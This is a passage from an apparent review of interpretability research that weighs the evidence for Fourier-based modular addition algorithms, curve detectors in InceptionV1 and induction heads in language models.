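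They ran this test on one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had released. Both gave almost identical discs, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. Under both kinds of attention, a and b were usually close together, as expected for a disc. In networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added, the most activating pairs were spread widely. They also counted holes in the shapes to distinguish discs from circles, and found mostly discs in the first layer for both kinds of attention.

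The paper concludes that the Clock, defined as attention computing the summed angle, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Its theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, which already excludes a product of the two. The plots of the released networks don't depend on that assumption and are much stronger evidence.

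Even so, saying that the networks use "the same algorithm" slightly overstates their similarity. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older metrics on all possible inputs, the scores of networks with ordinary and constant attention overlapped so much that neither metric could always separate them. But the groups still differed on average, and the paper's table rates the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong. The paper also reports that some neurons under ordinary attention receive a wave in a + b. Attention seems to do some of the multiplying, though far less than the Clock requires.

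Part of the disagreement comes from measuring neurons at different points. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the neurons' activations, after the ReLU. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025) found that a sum of two waves, one in a and one in b, fits the first-layer neurons' inputs well, before the ReLU. Both findings can be right, because passing a sum of waves through a ReLU creates products of those waves.

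Neither 2025 paper settles how the original network works. The disc experiments all used networks with modulus 59, trained on 90% of the pairs with very light weight decay. The original network differed in all three respects, and two of its attention heads seemed to multiply sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues also found the summed angle at the output of the MLP layer, whereas in the Clock that the disc experiments ruled out, it appears at the output of attention. The original network could be a near-Pizza, or its heads could do more of the multiplying than those in the later networks. Plotting its neurons' inputs in the same way would probably answer the question.

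A more recent result also leaves the matter unsettled, though it seems to favour the Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using a wide range of learning rules. They found the same Fourier computation, and not the Pizza, under every rule that led to grokking. They checked which input frequencies the networks used, how well a trigonometric formula fitted the logits, and whether the results were consistent across seeds and rules. But their networks receive the two numbers side by side, with separate weights for each. In the disc experiments, networks of that design neither formed Pizza discs nor computed the summed angle in their first layer, so ruling out the Pizza in such a network is not evidence for the Clock.

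### A few frequencies or all of them?

The original network used five of 56 frequencies, but He and colleagues found that theirs used all 11 available. McCracken and colleagues traced this difference to the design of the network. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns nearly every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They list the reason for this as an open question.

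They also propose one description for all the variants, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1, 5 or 9, so it is 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

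A neuron can pick out a coset. With modulus 12 and frequency 3, its wave repeats every four numbers, so it responds equally to 0, 4 and 8. With modulus 13, which is prime, no wave repeats early. At frequency 3, a wave that peaks at 0 has the following values:

| Number | Value of the wave |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 and 8 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 12 | 0.12 |
| All others | below 0 |

The seven numbers with positive values form an approximate coset, a blurred version of 0, 4 and 8. A neuron with another frequency picks out a different blurred set. Once the network combines enough frequencies, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

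The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, or O(log n). The paper proves this for frequencies chosen at random. By its formula, seven frequencies at modulus 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by a quarter of its own score. Doubling the modulus adds about one more frequency. The number of frequencies in trained networks also followed a logarithmic curve, over moduli of very different sizes. With modulus 66, which isn't prime, networks of every type preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. This is good evidence for the description, because we wouldn't expect it from waves in general.

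However, the description is this general partly because it leaves out the disputed steps. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that quite different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the same features. Their result supports the claim that networks combine a limited number of periodic features, but it can't show how a particular network computes those features from a and b.

### How pure are the waves?

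Some networks learn nearly square waves instead of sines. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97, and found input weights that jump between a high and a low value, with few values in between. The output phase was still the sum of the two input phases, which matches the doubled-phase rule when the input phases are equal. In all 15 seeds, every neuron with a clear periodic pattern had the same main frequency in its input and output weights.

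A square wave is a sum of sines, and the sine at its main frequency accounts for about 81% of its variance. The rest comes from sines at odd multiples of that frequency. These networks therefore have single-frequency periodic structure, but their weights are not sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Swaroop suggests that ReLU causes the square waves, since they gave higher accuracy than cosines in hand-built ReLU networks. ReLU can't be the whole explanation, because He's team trained ReLU networks whose weights were very close to cosines.

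The same paper reports a test of how much the frequencies and phases matter. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the trained network got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and phases, replaced its weights with ideal waves and left out everything else. Average accuracy rose to 95.8%, which shows that the network already contained nearly all the information it needed.

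*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that training doesn't always give a neuron a main frequency. A lone ReLU neuron can start out active on a single pair of numbers, and training can then make it inactive on every pair. Its weights then stop changing, with all frequencies equally strong. This happens with a probability above zero for any prime modulus of 5 or more. A neuron can also stay active by memorizing one pair.

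A single neuron can't learn modular addition, so the proof doesn't undermine findings about whole networks. But the proof does mean "every neuron has one frequency" should refer only to the neurons a network uses. The others seem to matter little. When Swaroop switched off all the neurons without a clear periodic pattern, accuracy changed by only 0.0004 on average. Sager and colleagues found that about 84 of the 256 neurons in one layer of their standard network were nearly unused. Giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size brought almost all of them into use, and the Fourier computation stayed the same.

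The figures hardest to reconcile with the Fourier claim come from the Pizza paper. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task, and in 12% or fewer of those with two to four layers. They compared Clock and Pizza only in models with circular embeddings. Some of the excluded models had embeddings arranged along a line or along three-dimensional loops, which the team left for future work.

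Two thirds of the networks failed the team's test for circular embeddings, but that doesn't show that they lacked Fourier features. An embedding passed only if its four largest directions of variation were, on average, at least 99.5% pure waves. If two circles are about the same size, those directions can mix their frequencies, and the embedding fails even though it consists entirely of sines and cosines. The loops resembled Lissajous curves, which sine waves of different frequencies trace, but the line-like embeddings may be real exceptions. The team also varied the attention rate from 0 to 1, so most of the networks weren't ordinary transformers.

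Work on multiplication suggests that researchers can also miss periodic structure when it follows an unfamiliar ordering of the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0, so we can replace each nonzero number with its exponent and multiply by adding exponents. Researchers had earlier reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels the numbers by their exponents to analyse such a transformer, and extends the Fourier account to multiplication.

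### Why training selects waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data, whereas the theory of He and his colleagues assumes frequencies from the start. If we fix a and let b vary, the answer is always b shifted by a, so the statistics that drive early training are shifts round the circle. Shifting a wave produces another wave of the same frequency, which is not true of patterns in general. The frequencies therefore hardly affect one another early in training, and each grows at a rate that depends on its own strength. The strongest frequency in a neuron again outgrows the others, but the neuron grows only if that frequency is strong enough to overcome weight decay.

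Weight decay acted like a threshold in the paper's experiments, in which a tenth of the training labels were random. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the labels and got none of the test sums right. With weight decay of 0.0005, it learned to add and ignored the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to train. The derivation assumes small initial weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU. It also describes only the early part of training.

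Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why training should end in a circle. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that 97 possible answers will spread out over 96 dimensions, as far from one another as possible. The team calculated that this arrangement improves the loss by only a bounded amount compared with a circle, while its weight-decay penalty grows in proportion to the number of answers. With enough weight decay, the circle is therefore better. They also argue that the output weights form a circle first and then draw the embeddings into the same plane. Their theory covers only a single circle, but most trained networks use several.

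The pattern also appears when the modulus isn't prime. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a network with 1,024 neurons learned addition modulo 15. Each neuron converged to one frequency, and its input phases summed to its output phase.

### Which claims are durable?

Single-frequency periodic structure has held up in all of these studies, in networks with and without attention, with different moduli, and under learning rules that don't use ordinary gradients. The usual description, "sines and cosines at a few frequencies", is too specific, because the waves can be square and some designs use nearly every frequency. The line-like embeddings in the Pizza paper are still the best place to look for a counterexample.

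Later study has narrowed the claim about the mechanism. The first and last steps still hold. Networks place numbers on circles, and the logits peak where c equals a + b. For the step in between, Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies sines and cosines. For networks with constant attention, a better account is that the network adds the two embeddings and a layer of neurons with evenly spread phases doubles the angle. Most of the ordinary transformers that researchers have tested since probably work the same way, with some help from attention.

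The 2023 claim that every network trained with weight decay used "some variation" of the original algorithm is harder to judge. Later work has refuted it unless the Pizza algorithm counts as a variation. If it does, the claim has survived, but we learn little from it about how the networks combine a and b.

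## What is the evidence for curve detectors?

The evidence for curve detectors comes from several incomplete tests with different weaknesses. Nobody can test an image classifier on every possible photograph, the way Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every possible sum, and no formula gives the right answer for each photograph.

Most of these tests concern a single network, InceptionV1, which learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into categories. It has about 10,000 neurons. Because the network is convolutional, it applies each neuron at every position on a grid, so each neuron has many activations per photograph, one for each patch of the image.

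A team at OpenAI spent months studying ten neurons in layer 3b and in 2020 published evidence about what these neurons respond to. A sequel, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), examined how the network's weights produce those responses.

The team claimed that each of the ten neurons responds to curves in a preferred orientation. An arch and a bowl have orientations 180 degrees apart. The response fades as the curve turns away from the preferred orientation, but it holds across a wide range of radii and is largely unaffected by colour, brightness and texture. The team also claimed that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations. InceptionV1 was trained only to name what was in a photograph, with no explicit training to detect curves.

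### What the neurons respond to in photographs

The team began with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a neuron respond more strongly. For all ten neurons, this produced a picture of a curve, even when the team rewarded the procedure for making pictures that differed from one another. This is evidence that the neurons don't respond about equally to several unrelated things, the way one neuron that Olah and colleagues found responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization also suggests that curves cause the response, because it changes the image and measures the effect.

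But feature visualization only finds what drives a neuron to an extreme. A neuron could respond most to curves and still spend most of its time responding weakly to something else. To check this, the team looked at how one of the ten, neuron 379, responded to patches of ImageNet photographs. It was active in only 11% of cases, and strong responses were exponentially rarer than weak ones. The type of image changed steadily with the neuron's input, measured before the network turns negative values into zero:

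| Input to neuron 379 | Typical patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, patches with no arc, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the patches with the strongest responses show clocks, so the team tested whether the neuron was detecting clocks rather than curves. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that activation's exact contribution to the neuron's input. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

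One member of the team then sorted more than 800 patches by eye, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and patches with no curve. The groups separated well by activation, but many patches labelled as having no curve still activated the neuron. When the team weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because tracing the contributions had revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed.

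This may be right, because the labeller had trouble with afterimages and found it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. But it is the weakest part of the evidence, because only one person labelled the images and the people who proposed the hypothesis also decided which labels were mistakes. A second labeller from outside the team would have made the figure much more convincing.

The labels also don't show how many curves the neuron misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patch in 1,000 produces a strong response and always contains a curve, and that the labeller also finds a curve in 1% of the other 999. There would then be about ten curves without a strong response for every curve with one. The team saw a pattern like this, so they didn't publish the usual statistics on how many curves the neuron catches. The photographs are therefore much better evidence that a strong response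 means a curve is present than that a curve produces a strong response.

### Turning photographs and drawing curves

The team tested the second statement by choosing the curves themselves. They first rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons, a step at a time, and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Each neuron responded over a limited range of angles, and as one neuron's response weakened, another's grew stronger. Rotating a photograph doesn't change its objects, colours or textures, so these can't easily explain why different neurons respond at different angles.

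"Curve Detectors" also used artificial drawings of curves, a method borrowed from neuroscience, to control orientation and radius separately. The best of these drawings raised neuron 379's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. Filling in the shapes or colouring them made little difference. The neuron responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, which makes sense because a tighter curve of the same length turns through more directions.

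The neurons also respond a little to straight edges, so they might detect any shape with edges in the right orientations. To test this, the team drew pairs of straight lines that met at a corner. A neuron responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The team then rounded off the corner in stages, and the response grew at every stage, which shows that the neurons respond to roundness as well as to the orientation of the edges.

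In these experiments, barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shifted a detector's response by several standard deviations, so the smooth pattern holds only on average. The team varied just two properties of the drawings and expected that changing pixels freely would expose worse failures.

The neurons also prefer curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. One suggestion is that many curves in photographs have such lines, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. The preference may instead help the network detect fur, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors. The team didn't settle on an explanation. If the preference does help detect fur, the neurons have a modest second function.

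InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers. The team compared them using polar plots of each neuron's response to curves facing different directions. In the first two layers, neurons that respond to curves in one direction also respond weakly to curves in the opposite direction. This second response is gone in the third layer, 3b. In the fourth, one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thought it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They acknowledged that the difference between a curve and an object in this layer is a matter of judgement.

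### Can feature visualizations mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualization can be completely unrelated to what a neuron does with photographs. They built a neuron into InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs, although its visualization shows a doughnut. It works as follows:

1. A small added classifier determines whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. This is easy because visualizations start as noise and never look like photographs.
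2. If the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the signal from an existing doughnut neuron and lets through the signal from a feather neuron.
3. If the input is synthetic, it blocks the feather signal and lets through the doughnut signal.
4. The new neuron adds the two signals together, one of which is always zero.

The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Adding a copy of this circuit for every neuron in the last layer shuffled the visualizations of the whole layer but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the circuit made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, a different method made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

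Nobody tampered with the curve detectors in this way, so the demonstration alone isn't a reason to doubt them. If a visualization shows what a "cat" neuron looks for, it should activate much the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in ordinary networks, which are more relevant here, and found that visualizations and photographs mostly take different paths through the network. They also proved that visualizations are guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network. They still consider the method useful, but it isn't sufficient evidence on its own.

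Most of the evidence for curve detectors doesn't depend on visualizations, including the activations on photographs, the hand labels and the rotated photographs. The contributions from the previous layer are calculated with plain arithmetic, but the team used visualizations to show which patterns they represented, so interpreting them partly depends on visualizations.

The drawn curves involve no optimization, but a single arc on a plain background is still very unlike a photograph, and the network might process it differently. The rotated photographs are a useful check because the detectors show the same preference for orientation in these natural images.

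The evidence that InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation is strong even without the visualizations. The claim that these neurons respond to nothing else loses more support without them, because the varied visualizations were one of the main arguments for it and the hand labels leave 45% of the output in doubt.

### How lines become curves

The sequel's main result is an account of how InceptionV1 builds these neurons from simpler ones. The first layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a stripe at one angle. The network combines them into rough line detectors, and those into better line detectors and small curve detectors. The neurons in 3b then combine lines and small curves into larger curves.

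At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from detectors whose lines follow the shape it prefers. A neuron that prefers arches, for example, is excited by rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. A neuron that prefers bowls has roughly the same weights, turned upside down. The team calls this equivariance. It makes the circuit far easier to explain, because someone who understands one of the ten neurons mostly understands the other nine. The same is true of many of the line detectors that feed them.

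The team tested this account by building curve detectors themselves. They wrote a short Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. They chose the weights from their understanding of the algorithm, without copying them from InceptionV1. They then showed the same drawn curves to both sets of neurons. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons approximate InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of conference slides, presents this result as one answer to how the researchers know they aren't fooling themselves.

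This is a demanding test of understanding, because a vague account of the circuit wouldn't specify 50,000 weights, and a seriously wrong one would probably produce neurons that respond to the wrong shapes. The result also shows that wiring of this kind is enough to detect curves.

The hand-built circuit doesn't show that InceptionV1 detects curves in exactly this way, because different circuits can give similar outputs, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. But the team had already found the same arrangement of lines and curves in InceptionV1's own weights, so the claim rests on two kinds of evidence that support each other, while many claims about mechanisms have only one.

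The hand-written neurons are less robust than the natural ones to changes in colour and texture. The account therefore explains how the network detects the shape of a curve better than how it ignores everything else. Drawn curves are also an easy test because they lack the clutter of a photograph, so we can't infer from similar responses to them how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-written neurons replaced its own.

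Another limit is that the account of curve detectors explains how the curve neurons arise, but not what the network does with them afterwards. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, includes curve circuits among the well-understood examples, but points out that they aren't end-to-end, since their output is a hidden neuron and not the network's answer. The modular-addition account does run from the input to the logits, so researchers could check it against the network's loss.

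The slides include the kind of evidence that would fill this gap, but for a different feature. When the researchers removed a hidden neuron that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which links the neuron to particular mistakes in the output.

For this one network, the evidence for the mechanism is strong as far as layer 3b. The claim is also easier to establish than the corresponding one about modular addition. Detecting a curve by adding up lines along its path requires nothing like the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues had to explain, so a surprising alternative mechanism is less likely.

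### Curves between the neurons

The ten curve detectors were unusually easy to interpret. Olah estimated in 2020 that the researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in its early layers. Some of the remaining neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things.

The ten neurons in layer 3b's curve family also left some orientations poorly covered. These appeared in the plots as two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different directions, helped to fill the gaps.

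*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) looked for the missing orientations in combinations of neurons. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as sums of a few directions chosen from a large set. Gorton trained one on a group of neurons in 3b where curve detectors are concentrated, with eight times as many directions as neurons, and then tested the directions on the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used. Some directions closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered.

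Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons. An autoencoder split it mainly into three directions. Two responded to a single curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for using many directions at once. As the penalty rose, the double curve direction became weaker and the other two became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron carries two separate features, though the evidence comes from only one neuron at three penalty settings.

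These results narrow the original claim about the family, because the ten neurons don't cover every orientation. A claim about directions rather than individual neurons holds up better, since the network seems to represent the missing curves across several neurons.

Even the known detectors may extend beyond the neurons the team studied. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of layer 3b and found no direction that lay entirely within the group of neurons where most curve detectors are found. The directions that came closest had about 80% of their positive weight in that group, and curve detectors were prominent among them. A curve neuron is therefore probably a very good approximation of a feature that also involves other neurons slightly.

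Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and offers its results as examples that seem representative, without trying to show this systematically. The paper is still a valuable check on the curve detectors because Gorton, who was not on the original team, used a different method and found directions that closely matched the known neurons and responded to the same drawings. But Gorton studied exactly the same network, and even corrected a widely used copy whose normalization step differed slightly from the original. The study therefore provides no evidence about other networks.

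### Curves in brains and in other networks

Neuroscientists had found cells that respond to curves long before anyone looked for curve detectors in InceptionV1. In macaques, many neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, respond when an object's boundary has a certain curvature at a certain position around the object's centre. Some prefer sharp outward bulges, for example, and others prefer hollows. One team used a procedure similar to feature visualization on a V4 neuron and found that it responded especially strongly to a circular shape with lines sticking outwards, which resembles the comb pattern in InceptionV1.

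Human vision may also build curves from lines. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* proposes that people first represent an outline as a series of arcs, using filters that link line-detecting units at a constant turning angle. This resembles the wiring in InceptionV1, but a hypothesis about the brain is weak evidence for a claim about networks.

This background makes curve detectors more plausible, because curves are evidently useful for recognizing objects. But it also means the researchers knew what they might find. The same group's discovery of neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture was more impressive in this respect, because nobody had predicted such neurons.

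The best evidence from another network also comes from neuroscience. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet, an older image classifier, with the drawn shapes that the same researchers had used on monkeys. A model of curvature preference developed for V4 described some of AlexNet's units well. Those units kept their preferences when the shape moved, as V4 neurons do, and some photographs activated them more strongly than the drawn shapes did.

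The study was published before the work on InceptionV1 and so couldn't have been influenced by it, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, the V4 model describes the curvature of an object's outline at a position around its centre, whereas the claim about InceptionV1 concerns curves of one orientation and many radii. The study therefore supports the claim that other networks have units that respond to curved outlines, but not the more detailed claim that a family of neurons together covers all orientations.

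The OpenAI team made a much broader claim, that every vision model they had examined in detail contained curve-detecting neurons. They noted that the comb pattern also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. But they made this claim without specifying how many models they had examined, or how poor a match would have counted as a failure. Olah still listed as an open question how far the same features form in different models, and mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to learn meaningful features.

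The team planned three articles on curve detectors, covering their behaviour, their circuits and a comparison across models. It published the first two, but the nine-article series they appeared in never included the comparison. The claim that image networks in general contain curve detectors has therefore been asserted more than tested. It may well be true, and testing it would be fairly easy, because anyone could show the same drawn curves to a large sample of networks and count how many have neurons for each orientation.

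Such a count would need care with transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many image models. Nanda thinks the idea of one feature per neuron is mostly true of InceptionV1 but only slightly true of transformers. Searching single neurons could therefore miss curve detectors that exist as directions, as happened for some orientations in InceptionV1.

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) report a related finding from a study of seven vision transformers, which process an image as a set of square patches. They drew a blob and gradually moved one patch of its outline out of line with its neighbours. For each attention head, they measured the attention from the neighbouring patches to the moving one, and compared it with a control in which they rotated that patch to break the curve. An index of 8 meant that this attention was eight times as strong when the curve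 was intact.

Heads with a high index appeared across the models, mostly in the first four layers, and their attention peaked when the patch was exactly in line. The scores were fairly consistent between blobs, open curves and objects from ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.66.

The researchers also tested whether these heads help the network identify which patches belong to the same object. They trained a probe to predict this, then ablated the five heads with the highest index in the layers before it. In many of the models, the probe lost more accuracy on intact shapes than on scrambled ones, and the difference was often larger than after ablating random heads. The heads seem to contribute to grouping. But the probe did much better than chance even on the scrambled shapes, so the networks also use other cues.

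This is good evidence that transformers track continuous curves at an early stage, but it doesn't replicate the curve detector finding. The heads respond to whether a line continues from one patch to the next. The experiment didn't test whether any head responds more strongly to curves facing a particular way, and a head could link the patches of an outline equally well in every direction.

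## What is established about induction heads?

Researchers have looked for induction heads in dozens of language models and found them in almost every ordinary model with more than one layer, whereas most of the evidence for curve detectors comes from one network. The paper that made induction heads well known also proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of material earlier in the prompt to improve its predictions. That proposal has not held up as well as the finding that the heads exist.

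### How two heads copy a name

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursley", which some models read as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a model has already read "Mr Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs Durs". Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "ley":

1. The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. At the first "ley", it adds a record that the preceding token was "urs".
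2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "urs" and looks for earlier positions with a record of "urs". This leads it to the first "ley".
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the logit for "ley".

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, from each earlier position. It attends most strongly where a key matches the query, and copies the value from there. In an induction head, the key at each position describes the token before it, so the head attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

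This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. A model with such heads can correctly complete an invented name the second time it appears in a story.

### Why one layer isn't enough

In the first layer, the key at "ley" can reflect only the token "ley" and its position, because no head has yet brought in information from other positions. A first-layer head attending from the second "urs" therefore can't identify which earlier token came after an "urs". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise argues that two layers are needed because the two tokens the head must link share no information at first.

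In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied what one-layer models do instead, using transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. Each head learns rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely." In one of these models, ten of the 12 heads mostly copied, so C was usually A itself or something similar. But these heads copied a token only to places where the training data made it plausible, so they couldn't learn from the prompt that one unfamiliar token follows another.

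These heads also make mistakes because they compute where to attend separately from what to output. A head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

### Finding induction heads with random tokens

In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a more powerful way of copying. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and some second-layer heads, which the team named induction heads, built their keys from its output.

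They then showed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Random tokens follow none of the patterns in ordinary text, so a model can predict the repeats only by looking back at an earlier copy. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. They could easily have failed this test if they had only learned which words tend to go together.

The weights supported the same account. If it is right, the weights that compare queries with keys should make each token match itself, and the weights that turn values into logits should make each token raise its own logit. The team summarized both sets of weights by their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when tokens map to themselves. Random weights would have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but those of the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive. (A software bug introduced an error into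 the paper's diagram of which heads draw on which, and the authors later published a corrected version. The test with random tokens doesn't depend on that diagram.)

Repeated random tokens have since become the usual way to score a head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. At each token in the second copy, they measure how much of the head's attention goes to the token that came next in the first copy. The induction score is the average of these amounts:

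S = (1/50) × Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here r′ᵢ is the i-th token of the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that follows the same token in the first copy, and A is the share of attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁. A perfect induction head would score 1.

This score measures only where a head attends. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also require that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to. High-scoring heads don't always do this. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model with a billion parameters made the correct token less likely.

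### Other models, other teams

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found induction heads in all except those with one layer. Their team overlapped heavily with the one that discovered the heads, so detections by other groups are more informative. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models from the Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 families. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Yin and Steinhardt found broadly similar scores across 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 heads with scores above 0.3 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

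Induction heads are more distinct in some models than in others. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained their own models and found top scores close to 1 at 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, but well below 0.5 at one billion. They suggest that a wider network may spread the copying over more heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models with a built-in copying component, in which only four induction heads formed. Ordinary training apparently produces these heads because copying is useful, and produces fewer when another component does the copying.

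The claim that ordinary multi-layer transformers contain induction heads has held up. Each new family of models could have refuted it, and the test has a clear standard for failure. But Olsson and colleagues define the heads by what they do on repeated text, so finding one doesn't show how it works. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head seems to find the previous copy of the current token and fetch its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to it. This produces the same behaviour without needing a record of the preceding token.

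### Testing the two-head account

Even in a very small model, the wiring is more complicated than the two-head account suggests. The evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. Any such explanation implies that some of the network's internal values don't matter for that behaviour. The experimenter replaces those values with ones from unrelated inputs, and if the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

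*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post in the same series, applies this to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. Two of the second-layer heads did induction. The model's loss after tokens where induction tends to help was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the team gave the two induction heads an unrelated passage as input. The team then scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

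The two-head account recovered only 35%. The team tested its three parts separately and then improved it in stages:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adding the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Correcting for heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
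| Adding exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The weakest assumption was that the query comes only from the current token's embedding. Three other first-layer heads often attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes how the model represents that token before the induction head reads it. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one token. After "Mrs Durs", for example, an earlier "D" followed by "urs" may be a better match than "urs" alone. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token either. In "I've", where this model's tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I".

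A score of 35% is better than it sounds, because the replacement values disturb everything the explanation leaves out, including routine adjustments that later layers depend on. The score can also fall below zero or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true proportion. Some of the researchers who wrote the induction heads paper guessed roughly the right figures in advance, so they evidently didn't think the simple account was complete.

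The additions keep the basic procedure of finding an earlier match and copying what came next, but they change what counts as a match and how the information reaches the induction head. This leaves a less precise claim about the mechanism, that induction heads match recent tokens against earlier text, using a previous-token head and several other paths. The detailed evidence for those paths comes from one model with 16 heads.

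### "Most in-context learning"

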